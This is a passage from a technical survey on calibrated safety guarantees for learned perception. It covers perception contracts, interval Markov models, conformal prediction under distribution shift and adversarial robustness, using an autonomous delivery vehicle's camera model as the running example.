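Unlike a count, the proof gives a distance from the wall and covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, including sequences that never occurred in the data. Engineers can also check a new safety property against the same sets. But component bounds are attractive mainly because they can be reused when another component changes, and this one can't be reused with a different controller. The guarantee requires calibration runs made with the final controller, because another controller would take the car through different states. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with other controllers to future work.

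### Perception contracts and new controllers

A perception contract, which lists the allowed estimates for each true state, separates the network from the controller more cleanly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* gives two conditions for a region R of safe states:

- Conformance: for every state in R and every permitted environment, the network's estimate lies in the allowed set.
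- Correctness: from every state in R, and for every estimate in the allowed set, the controller keeps the system in R.

Conformance and correctness together keep the system in R indefinitely. The definition of conformance doesn't involve the controller, so a new controller that keeps the system in the same region needs only a new proof of correctness.

Engineers can prove correctness with standard tools, but they have only been able to check conformance on samples. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Its analysis can identify conditions that may break safety, such as a low sun. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses contracts while the car is driving. A learned model computes which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. This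 kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had previously ended in a safety violation, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 violations to failures of conformance.

Conformal prediction can supply the missing evidence for conformance if the score covers every state, not just those on one controller's route. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A pretrained detector draws a box around each chair, and the calibration adds a margin to every side. Each room is one calibration case, and its score is the smallest margin that makes the boxes enclose every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled positions in the room.

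Calibration on 400 simulated rooms, with a target of 85% and with 99% confidence in the calibration set, gave a worst-case margin of 0.75 metres. A comparison method that averaged over positions gave a margin of only 0.05 metres, but with it the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of test rooms and collided in 14%. With the worst-case margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 test rooms. Changing the route planner's settings raised the share of rooms with such a mistake from 54% to 64% for the averaged margin and from 0% to 2% for the worst-case margin.

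A margin of 0.75 metres would block many routes if the robot relied on a single view. But in a room where the margin is large enough, it is large enough from every sampled position. The robot can therefore treat a spot as free once any view shows it is free, without raising the failure probability. Even so, a passage 1.8 metres wide leaves only about 0.4 metres for the robot to plan in.

Dixit and colleagues also tested the robot in a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs, using a 0.73-metre margin obtained in the simulator. The robot stayed safe in 90% of the arrangements, while with the averaged margin it hit a chair in half of them. Three failures in 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence, so the trial is too small to confirm the 15% limit outside the simulator. The theorem also assumes that the robot's position is known and that the obstacles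 stand still, so the delivery vehicle could use this method for parked cars but not for pedestrians.

### Perception as an interval Markov decision process

The methods so far treat any error beyond the bound as a possible failure. Many such errors do no harm, especially if the next image corrects them. To account for this, engineers can model how often each size of error occurs. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes earlier models of this type, including a table of detection errors whose entries change with distance.

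Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build such a model from samples:

1. Divide the state space into tiles and the possible estimation errors into ranges. For their version of Mountain Car, there were 1,008 tiles.
2. Place the car in each tile, take 100 pictures, and count how many errors fall in each range. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each probability.
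3. For each tile and error range, use the known controller and dynamics to find every tile the car could enter next.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state and the transition probabilities are known only to within an interval. A model checker uses the worst-case probabilities and the worst-case next tile at every step to compute a lower bound on the probability of success, such as reaching the hilltop within 200 steps. Since the pictures come from every tile, the analysis for a new controller can reuse them.

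In a simpler test, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% to 84%, depending on the starting point, while in simulation all 1,000 runs succeeded in each of four data sets. Much of the gap between the guarantee and the simulations comes from the tiles, because the model checker's calculation allows for the worst position in a tile at every step. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 69.5%. For Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues report a success probability of at least 99.91%, but this figure is for starting states where the car is already near the hilltop and close to full speed.

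The intervals' 95% confidence also applies only to each tile separately, because the algorithm divides the allowed error among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With 1,008 tiles, some of the intervals may well be wrong, and a guarantee for the whole model would require wider ones.

The model also treats each picture's error as an independent random draw. Suppose a certain error occurs in 10% of pictures and its interval extends up to 20%. The model checker then calculates at most a 4% chance of the error in two successive pictures. If the error is caused by glare that lasts through both, the true chance is 10%. Scoring whole trajectories avoids this problem.

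Peper and colleagues then check whether the model still fits in a new environment. They collect new data there and use Bayesian inference to get a distribution over the error probabilities in each tile. Their confidence that the tile still fits is the share of that distribution inside the original intervals. They conclude, with this confidence, that the system in the new environment succeeds with at least the probability that the model checker found.

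For the simulated agent, the confidence was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from the unchanged environment, and zero in all ten from environments with a large shift. The two groups don't overlap, but the agent's success rate had fallen to about 50% or less in the shifted environments, and Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts that they couldn't classify. The reported confidence is the median over tiles, so up to half of the tiles may fit worse. Their theorem applies to the most cautious version, which uses the worst tile. Wider intervals would raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed probability of success.

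### Known dynamics, starting states and simulated data

All these proofs rely on a model of how the system responds to commands. The racing study assumes that the tyres never slip, so a car that skidded could leave its reachable sets even if every perception error stayed within its bound. Engineers can calibrate a dynamics model in the same way as a perception model. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a simple model to recorded motion and puts a conformal bound on its prediction error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) does this for a learned model and combines the steps with either a union bound or Cleaveland and colleagues' weights. The bound on the dynamics error then uses part of the failure budget, and for a claim about the real vehicle, the recordings must come from that vehicle.

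*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set from such methods contains a future trajectory with the stated probability but may differ greatly from the full set of reachable states. A state outside the set may therefore be reachable but uncommon in the data.

Geng and colleagues' method also depends on the distribution of starting states. The reachable sets begin from every permitted starting state, but the 95% guarantee is an average over the starting states as distributed in the calibration runs. In Mountain Car, these were spread evenly between −0.55 and −0.45. The guarantee would still hold if the network broke its bound on every run from the lowest twentieth of that range and on no others, but it would give no assurance for a car that always started there.

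The results for these calibrated and interval-based methods all come from simulation, except for Dixit and colleagues' trials in a real room. Trajectory scores require the exact true state at every step, which simulators provide. On a street, the delivery vehicle's engineers would have to measure the true distance in every frame of every encounter.

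## When operating data differ from calibration data

Suppose the engineers do measure those distances and get a valid bound from a summer of recordings in one town, and the company then sends the vehicle to another town for the winter. The bound may fail there, because every guarantee so far assumes that future encounters come from the same process as the calibration set. A change in that process is called a distribution shift.

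The data can change in several ways, which need different remedies:

- **Changed inputs (covariate shift).** On the old route 20% of encounters happened at night, and on the new one 40% do. A given picture still implies the same range of true distances.
- **Changed label frequencies (label shift).** Cyclists rise from 10% to 30% of the road users that a classifier has to label, but a cyclist looks the same as before.
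- **Changed relation between input and answer.** A knock tilts the camera, and a picture that used to mean 8 metres now means 7.
- **Dependence over time.** Fog lasts all week, so a large distance error on Monday makes another on Tuesday more likely.
- **Shift caused by the system.** Pedestrians learn that the vehicle always brakes early, and they start stepping out in front of it.

One event often causes several of these changes. Snow changes the pictures, the way people walk and what a given picture implies about distance. Operators can detect changed inputs from unlabelled pictures of the new town, but they need measured distances to detect a change in the relation between picture and distance. All these changes are accidental, unlike an attacker's deliberate manipulation. Operators can cause similar changes by altering a language model's settings.

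### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the inputs have changed, the engineers can weight the calibration encounters to match the new proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each case a weight w equal to its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of such inputs in operation divided by their frequency in calibration. For the new route, a night encounter has a weight of 40/20 = 2 and a day encounter 60/80 = 0.75.

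Each calibration score then gets the share

w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(X)],

where X is the new input. The new case's own share goes to an imaginary infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary split conformal threshold.

Weighting guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α in the new conditions, provided that the weights are correct and the answer still depends on the input as before. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 aerofoil noise measurements, with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% when they changed the mix of inputs. Because they had created the shift themselves, they knew the correct weights, and using them raised coverage to 90.8%.

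Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². With the weights above, 1,000 encounters have an effective sample size of 800. This reduction matters more when failures are rare. For a 0.05% failure rate, the threshold for a night encounter is infinite unless the calibration set has about 4,000 encounters, twice the usual minimum. If the calibration set contains no snow, the ratio for snow is infinite and weighting cannot help.

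A claim about one installed threshold needs a stronger guarantee than average coverage. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, describes a simple conservative method by Park and colleagues. If no input is more than B times as common in operation as in calibration, the failure rate in operation can't be more than B times the rate in calibration. With B = 2, the engineers can therefore certify the camera model at 0.025% on calibration data instead of 0.05%. This takes 14,754 encounters without a violation instead of 7,376, at the same 2.5% chance of a wrong certificate.

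Pournaderi shows that the penalty for using the weighted method is often smaller than the largest weight suggests. In one example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration population to about 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of 21. For a 5% failure rate, the penalty depends on the average weight over the 5% of new cases with the largest weights, which is only 5.2. At the failure rates the vehicle needs, however, the average is the full 21, because the subgroup accounts for all of the 0.05% of new cases with the largest weights.

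The engineers also have to estimate the ratio, and small mistakes matter. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss of coverage is at most half the average error in the weights. If the engineers estimate the night share at 40% and it is really 41%, that limit is 1 percentage point, or 20 times the camera model's allowance. Estimating a ratio for whole pictures is far harder than estimating one for day and night.

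The engineers can use the same information more safely by setting separate bounds for day and night. With the earlier bounds of 0.05% by day and 0.2% at night, the same mistake in the night share raises the weighted average by only 0.0015 percentage points. To support the night bound at 95% confidence, they need about 1,500 night encounters without a violation. They must also check that conditions within each group haven't changed, since nights in the old town may have been better lit.

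Weighting also works when label frequencies change, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. Each calibration cyclist gets a weight of 30/10 = 3 and each pedestrian a weight of 70/90, or about 0.78. The program doesn't know the new road user's label, so it tries each possible label with the matching weight. The engineers need the new label frequencies, which they can estimate by labelling a sample from the new route.

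### How a small shift cancels a small error rate

Engineers who can't describe a shift may still be able to put an upper bound on its size. The usual measure is total-variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. A distance of 0.05 means that no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between them.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that needs no assumption about how the cases are related. The engineers choose fixed weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, without looking at the data. The loss of coverage is then at most

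Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of those two cases.

If d is 0.05 for every calibration case, the loss can be up to 9.75 percentage points, so a claimed failure rate of 1% could rise to almost 11%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) gives a tighter bound for calibration cases that are independent and share one distribution. The loss is then at most d, so the 1% could rise to at most 6%. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the bound still allows a 5% failure rate even if the calibrated rate is zero.

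To support the camera model's 0.05% limit, the distance between the calibration and operating distributions would have to be below 0.0005. A single new kind of encounter that makes up 1 in 2,000 encounters on the new route would be enough to reach that threshold. Ruling out such a kind with 95% confidence takes 5,990 encounters on the new route, and the engineers could use those encounters to test the camera model directly. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical usefulness of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable.

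These are worst-case losses, and the real loss may be much smaller. Barber and colleagues show that only the change in the scores matters. If the new town has red buses instead of blue ones, and bus color doesn't affect the camera model's distance estimates, the distance errors stay the same even though the pictures differ. To use this result in a safety case, however, the engineers need scores from the new town, and computing those scores requires the true distances there.

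The bound is more useful for slow drift, because engineers can give recent cases more weight. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for long periods, while the weighted version stayed close to it. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights keep the full guarantee, whereas weights based on an inaccurate likelihood ratio can weaken it.

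Rare failures again limit this method. The infinite score has at least a 1 − ρ share of the total weight, so a target failure rate of 0.05% requires ρ to be at least 0.9995. An encounter's weight then takes about 1,400 further encounters, or 69 hours of driving, to halve, so the threshold adapts too slowly to follow a change in the weather.

### Thresholds for an assumed amount of shift

Engineers can instead make the threshold strict enough for every shift up to a chosen size. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method by Cauchois and colleagues that does this for a family of distance measures called f-divergences. Given a radius, the method finds a calibration failure rate low enough to keep the true failure rate below α for every distribution within that radius.

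For chi-squared divergence, a member of this family, the worst failure rate in operation is p + √(r·p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate in calibration and r is the radius. The radius for Pournaderi's growing subgroup is 0.2. To guarantee a 1% failure rate within that radius, the engineers must calibrate at 0.046%, which takes about 6,600 encounters without a violation instead of the 299 needed to calibrate at 1%. They cannot determine from the calibration data whether 0.2 is large enough.

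A physical limit on the change is easier to defend. Suppose tests of the camera mount show that it can tilt at most half a degree, and that this adds at most 0.2 metres to any distance overestimate. The engineers can then add 0.2 metres to the threshold and keep the original failure rate. This works even though the tilt changes the relation between picture and distance, a change that reweighting generally can't correct.

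Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the same kind of assumption for image classifiers. They assume that the shift moves each image by at most a distance ρ (unrelated to the ρ above) and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, so no score can rise by more than Lρ. They treat ρ as known in advance instead of estimating it from data, and consider this natural where physical constraints limit the disturbance.

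Siahkali and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with an 80% coverage target. With an uncorrected threshold, its prediction sets contained the correct digit for 72.1% of slightly altered pictures and 23.9% of heavily altered ones. The researchers then recalibrated on the altered pictures without true labels, using the classifier's own guesses where it was confident and random labels elsewhere. This raised coverage of the heavily altered pictures only to 52.5%. Calibration with true labels restored it to 80.3%. However, the average prediction set then contained 5.5 of the ten digits, so the classifier may no longer be much use even when new labels restore the guarantee.

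### Updating the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the threshold as errors occur. Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed failure rate α with a working rate αₜ, which they update after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error lowers the working rate, which enlarges the next prediction set. Each success raises the rate slightly.

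After T cases, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

whatever the sequence of cases. This follows from adding up the updates, because αₜ can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ. With Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a starting rate of 10% and 10,000 cases, the limit is 0.905/50, or 1.8 percentage points. For a starting rate and target of 1%, it is 2.0 points, so the observed error rate could be almost 3%. To get within 0.05 points of the camera model's 0.05% target, the vehicle would need about 400,000 encounters, or 20,000 hours of driving.

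Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and plotted four for which a fixed failure rate clearly did not work, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept average coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. Such an average is a reasonable standard for a forecaster who predicts daily and can tolerate some bad weeks.

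A guarantee on the long-run average error rate allows errors to cluster. A vehicle with a 1% target may make 100 errors in 10,000 encounters, and all of them could fall in one snowy week. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream as a weaker guarantee. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a method can meet the target exactly while using no information about the data. For a 1% target, it could return every possible distance in 99 of every 100 encounters and the empty set in the remaining one.

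At very low failure rates, the update rule comes close to doing this. Suppose the working rate is 0.05% and the step size is 0.005. One error lowers the rate to about −0.45%, which makes the threshold infinite. Each success raises the rate by only 0.00025 percentage points, so the threshold stays infinite for about 1,800 encounters. The vehicle would have to treat every pedestrian as dangerously close for 90 hours of driving. A smaller step size would avoid this, but the threshold would then react more slowly to real changes.

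Adaptive conformal inference also requires the true answer soon after each prediction. A vehicle with a laser scanner accurate enough to supply the true distance could use the scanner to brake instead of relying on the prediction. If engineers label the recordings overnight, the fleet uses the old threshold all day. Even with instant labels, the threshold grows only after an error. The method can therefore supplement a tested safety margin, but it can't establish that the vehicle meets its target in the next encounter.

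### When the vehicle changes its own data

A new safety margin, like a new controller, changes what the camera sees, so it can invalidate the data engineers used to set the margin. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) presents a method that calibrates repeatedly and allows for this effect each time.

They run a batch of missions with the current margin r₀ and compute a threshold q from the scores, with a stated confidence. They also need a sensitivity κ, which limits how much a score can rise for each unit of change in the margin. The new margin r must satisfy

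q + κ|r − r₀| ≤ r.

Suppose the vehicle's current margin is 1 metre, the threshold is 1.3 metres and κ is 0.2. The smallest margin that works is 1.375 metres. A margin of 1.3 metres isn't enough, because the 0.3-metre increase could itself add 0.06 metres to the error. If κ were 1 or more, no larger margin would satisfy the condition, because the possible error would grow at least as fast as the margin. In that case the method returns to an initial margin that the engineers must already know to be safe.

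Cherenson and Panagou simulated three light and three heavy drones carrying a load together. They calibrated margins for the error in each drone's lifting force over five rounds of 500 missions. The target was 90% coverage for each type of drone, with 95% confidence. The final margins covered 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. The worst-case allowance made the margins larger than the target required.

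They derived κ from the equations and known limits of the simulated system. The vehicle's engineers could do something similar for its speed and camera angle, but they have no equation for how pedestrians will react to a more cautious vehicle. The engineers would need to test the new margin on real streets for long enough that local people get used to the vehicle.

Some shifts that a system causes are easier to correct because its designers know the probabilities before and after the change. If dispatch software raises the share of trips past a school from 20% to 50%, the weights are exactly 2.5 for those trips and 0.625 for the rest. Barber and colleagues cite work by Fannjiang and colleagues that applies reweighting where the designer controls the inputs. The weights remain valid only if the extra traffic doesn't change the encounters on each route.

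### Detecting a change

Engineers can also use conformal scores to test exchangeability while the vehicle operates, an approach for which Barber and colleagues cite Vovk. The test is called a conformal test martingale and works like a series of fair bets:

1. After each encounter, compute the fraction of all scores so far that are at least as large as the newest one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happened earlier.
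2. Start with one unit of imaginary money and bet before each encounter that the fraction will be very small, which would mean an unusually large error.
3. Raise an alarm if the money reaches 100 units.

Fair bets don't make money on average, so if the data haven't shifted, the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

The test can take a long time to raise an alarm after a shift. Suppose the bet multiplies the money by 10 when a score is among the worst 0.05% and otherwise loses about 0.45% of it. If a shift makes such scores ten times as common, the money takes about 660 encounters to grow from 1 to 100, which is 33 hours of driving with about three violations. If the shift only doubles the violation rate, the money tends to shrink, and the test may never raise an alarm. Even the best bet for a doubled rate takes about 24,000 encounters, or 1,200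 hours. The money also shrinks during normal driving, which delays the alarm further unless the engineers restart the test.

Pooling data from 100 vehicles would cut the 33 hours to 20 minutes if the true distances were available immediately. But the pooled test might miss a fault in one vehicle's camera, and a sudden snowfall could affect the whole fleet before the test raised an alarm.

Liang and colleagues use a simpler monitor, which compares the number of errors in recent windows of time with the number expected and restarts calibration when the difference is too large. With N abrupt changes in T cases, the average coverage error shrinks in proportion to √((N + 1)/T). They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method based on past scores has a better worst-case rate. The alarm level in their proof is so high that, after about 10,000 quiet encounters, a model that began to fail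 every time could continue for more than 6,000 encounters without an alarm. An engineer would need a much lower level, which their theorem doesn't cover.

Other detectors compare only the inputs, so they don't need true answers. They can react quickly, but a change in the inputs may not affect the errors.

### Supply-chain predictions during the pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test how much real shifts matter. The study covered eight tasks from a supply-chain data set, such as predicting the payment terms or shipping point of an order. Lee trained decision-tree models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later data. Lee aimed for 90% coverage and repeated each task with 50 random seeds. Every calibration set had more than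 35,000 cases, so sampling error can't explain the results.

The table compares average coverage on the other half of the February–July data with coverage after July. The last column shows how much coverage dropped in a comparison test that used only pre-pandemic data.

| Predicted item | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop in points | Drop in 2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
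| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms, by item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms, by order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Seven of the eight tasks met the target on data from the first months of the pandemic, and six of those seven then fell below it. Meeting the target shortly before deployment was therefore poor evidence that a task would meet it in the following months. The 2019 test makes it less likely that ordinary change over time explains the drop, although Lee used a shorter training period for that test.

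Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the one that lost almost no coverage. The size of their signals had little relation to the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19. The models' confidence was also misleading, rising in the three worst tasks as coverage fell sharply.

Two of those three models relied mainly on the order's identification number, which is almost always new in later data, so they could look accurate in training for reasons that don't last. But the numbers would also have been new in the 2019 test, so they can't be the whole explanation. Lee proposes measuring how much a model depends on its most important input and treating a share above 40% as a warning. Across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, this warning caught five of the six tasks with a large drop and gave one false alarm. Lee chose the 40% threshold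 using the supply-chain tasks. The measure was also much less informative for neural networks, so it offers little help with a camera model.

Adaptive conformal inference recovered 47.5 to 71.8 percentage points of coverage in the three worst tasks, but the prediction sets for the sales group grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Only the shipping-condition model remained usable, with sets containing about 30% of its 45 categories. Retraining every quarter recovered 18.9 percentage points for that model in a single run, but raised the sales-group model's coverage only from 0% to 2.2%.

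### Matching the remedy to the change

The engineers can use the following checklist before they move the delivery vehicle. Several changes may occur together, and each remedy needs evidence from the new conditions.

| Change | Suitable remedy | Evidence that its assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Separate bounds for each condition, averaged using the new shares; likelihood-ratio weights if the ratio is known | Logs from the new route that show the shares and contain no condition missing from calibration; labelled samples showing similar errors within each condition |
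| Label frequencies | Weights based on the labels | A labelled count from the new route; similar scores for each label in both places |
| Relation between input and answer | A margin for a known physical limit; otherwise new calibration | Tests of the camera mount and lens; measured distances after every repair |
| Dependence or drift over time | Whole days or sites as calibration cases; more weight on recent data | Violation rates that are steady from month to month and don't cluster by day or site |
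| Effects of the vehicle's own actions | New calibration with the final settings, or an allowance for sensitivity | Trials with the final controller, long enough for pedestrians to adapt |
| Unknown change | A fresh labelled test before full use, with a monitor afterwards | Enough new encounters to support the original failure rate |

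## When an adversary chooses the inputs

A fresh labelled test on the new route measures how often the camera model fails in the encounters that normally occur there. Someone who wants the vehicle to fail can search for the failing cases and cause them. Such cases can exist under a bound of 0.1% as long as they are rare in the calibration data. Engineers can correct for ordinary shift if they know that no kind of input will become more than, say, twice as common, but an adversary can make a 1-in-1,000 case occur every time.

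### Repeated attempts

Even an adversary who knows nothing about the model can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a model has an error rate of 0.1% per attempt, an adversary who makes 5,000 independent attempts has over a 99% chance of causing at least one error. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 cases without an error. Limiting the number of attempts is much easier. With only ten attempts, the chance is about 1% even at the original error rate of 0.1%. Blocking a user after ten suspicious requests therefore helps as much as a hundredfold improvement in the model, unless the user can simply open another account.

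The calculation treats each attempt as a random draw from the calibration distribution. An adversary who learns from earlier attempts will usually need fewer attempts to cause an error than the calculation predicts. If the model is deterministic, an input that causes an error once will cause it every time.

### What the adversary controls

A guarantee against an adversary has to specify what the adversary can do. Three powers matter for a calibrated bound:

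- **Changing an input within a limit.** The attacker alters each picture slightly before it reaches the camera model. Researchers call this evasion.
- **Corrupting the calibration data.** The attacker edits the recorded pictures or distances from which the engineers compute the bound. This is poisoning.
- **Reacting to past outputs.** The attacker watches when the vehicle brakes and chooses the next encounter accordingly.

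Most of the research concerns evasion. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how much evasion weakens an ordinary conformal bound. They used three standard image datasets, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and a coverage target of 90%. Under attack, the prediction sets contained the correct class for only 27%, 29% and 38% of images, respectively.

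The attacks were nearly invisible. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit was 0.125 for the first two collections and 0.25 for the third. A change of 0.125 spread evenly over a picture of 32 by 32 pixels alters each colour value by just over half a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps.

### Calibrating on the worst score

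Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for every change within a declared limit. For the delivery vehicle, the engineers would proceed as follows:

1. Declare the limit, for example a change of at most 0.03 to each picture.
2. For each calibration encounter, compute an upper bound on the score over all permitted changes. This is the largest distance overestimate that an attacker could have caused in that encounter.
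3. Sort these worst-case scores and take the one with the usual rank as the threshold.
4. In operation, subtract the threshold from the estimated distance as before.

The new encounter also has a worst-case score, which nobody can observe without the unaltered pictures. But that score is exchangeable with the worst-case calibration scores, so it lies at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The actual score is no higher than the worst-case score if the attacker stays within the limit, so it also lies at or below the threshold with at least that probability.

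Engineers can instead calibrate on ordinary scores and allow for the attack when the system is in use. For each possible answer, the program computes the lowest score that any picture within the attack limit of the received picture could give, and includes the answer if that score is at or below the threshold. The unaltered picture is one of those considered, so if the ordinary set would have contained the true answer, the enlarged set does too. The program must consider the reverse of the changes an attacker can make, which matters when the reverse is a different kind of change. For example, if an attacker can insert words into a text, the program must consider deletions from the text it receives.

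Both versions give a guarantee that holds on average. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) proves a version that holds with a stated confidence, for a controller whose changes shift the scores. The vehicle's engineers can again use the exact binomial bound, this time counting the encounters whose worst-case score exceeds 1 metre.

### Randomised smoothing

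The difficult step is computing the worst-case score. Randomised smoothing does it without any knowledge of the network's internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that it protects classifiers against changes of limited size, and Gendler and colleagues applied it to conformal scores. They run the model on many copies of a picture, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and average the scores. Two nearby pictures produce heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. For scores between 0 and 1, if the average is p for the original picture, then after a change of size r it is at most

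Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With noise twice as large as the permitted change, a threshold of 0.90 on the average score rises to 0.96.

In the experiments, smoothing with the higher threshold raised coverage under attack to slightly above 90%. Smoothing with the ordinary threshold achieved 87% to 88%, so most of the improvement came from the noise and from training the classifier on noisy pictures. The higher threshold accounted for the rest, and the proof of the coverage guarantee depends on it.

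The proof had a gap because it requires the exact average over all possible noise, whereas Gendler and colleagues estimated the average from 256 noisy copies, or 64 for the largest collection. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, added an allowance for the estimation error. With this allowance, the prediction sets contained every class in all three collections. Yan and colleagues then shrank the sets by reshaping the scores so that fewer lay close to the threshold and, for the 100-class collection, also retraining the classifier. The average set then had 2.3 of 10 classes, 18 of 100 and 59 of 1,000.

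### Neural-network verification

A verifier is a program that computes limits on a network's output over a region of inputs. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses one to bound the scores directly, either during calibration or in operation. The table gives coverage under attack and the average number of classes in a set, for a target coverage of 90%. The permitted change to an input was 0.03 for the 10-class collection and 0.02 for the others, both less than a quarter of the smallest limit Gendler and colleagues used.

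| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38 |
| Corrected smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Corrected smoothing, reshaped scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26 | 93.1%, 91 |
| Verification during calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 24 | 96.5%, 78 |
| Verification in operation | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 23 | 95.8%, 72 |

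These small attacks reduced the ordinary method's coverage by only one or two percentage points, and the robust methods overshot the target by up to ten. Part of the overshoot comes from loose bounds. The rest may come from attacks that the researchers' software did not find, but the experiment can't separate these two causes.

Verification also works for numerical predictions such as distances. In a simulated game, ordinary intervals for the players' total reward covered 74.5% of cases under the strongest attack. Verification during calibration raised coverage to 96.6% but made the intervals 64% longer.

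For the vehicle, it is better to run the verifier during calibration, because it is too slow to run while the vehicle is moving. It took about half a second per picture on the 10-class network and 7.2 seconds on a larger one. At those speeds, checking 7,376 recorded encounters of 100 frames each would take four days and two months, respectively. Both networks and their pictures were small, and Jeary and colleagues expect that for large networks exact verification will be infeasible and approximate verification will give bounds too loose to use.

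### Cheaper smoothing

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) has since made smoothing more efficient by replacing the average score with a yes-or-no test on each noisy copy. Suppose a label normally enters the set if at least 60% of the copies pass the test. If the permitted change is half the noise level, the share of passes can fall from 60% to 40%, so the robust version accepts the label at 40%. About 150 copies were enough on the 10-class collection, where earlier methods needed up to 10,000. At a permitted change of 0.02, the sets were half as large as those from verification. The ranking in the table therefore depends on which smoothing method is compared with verification.

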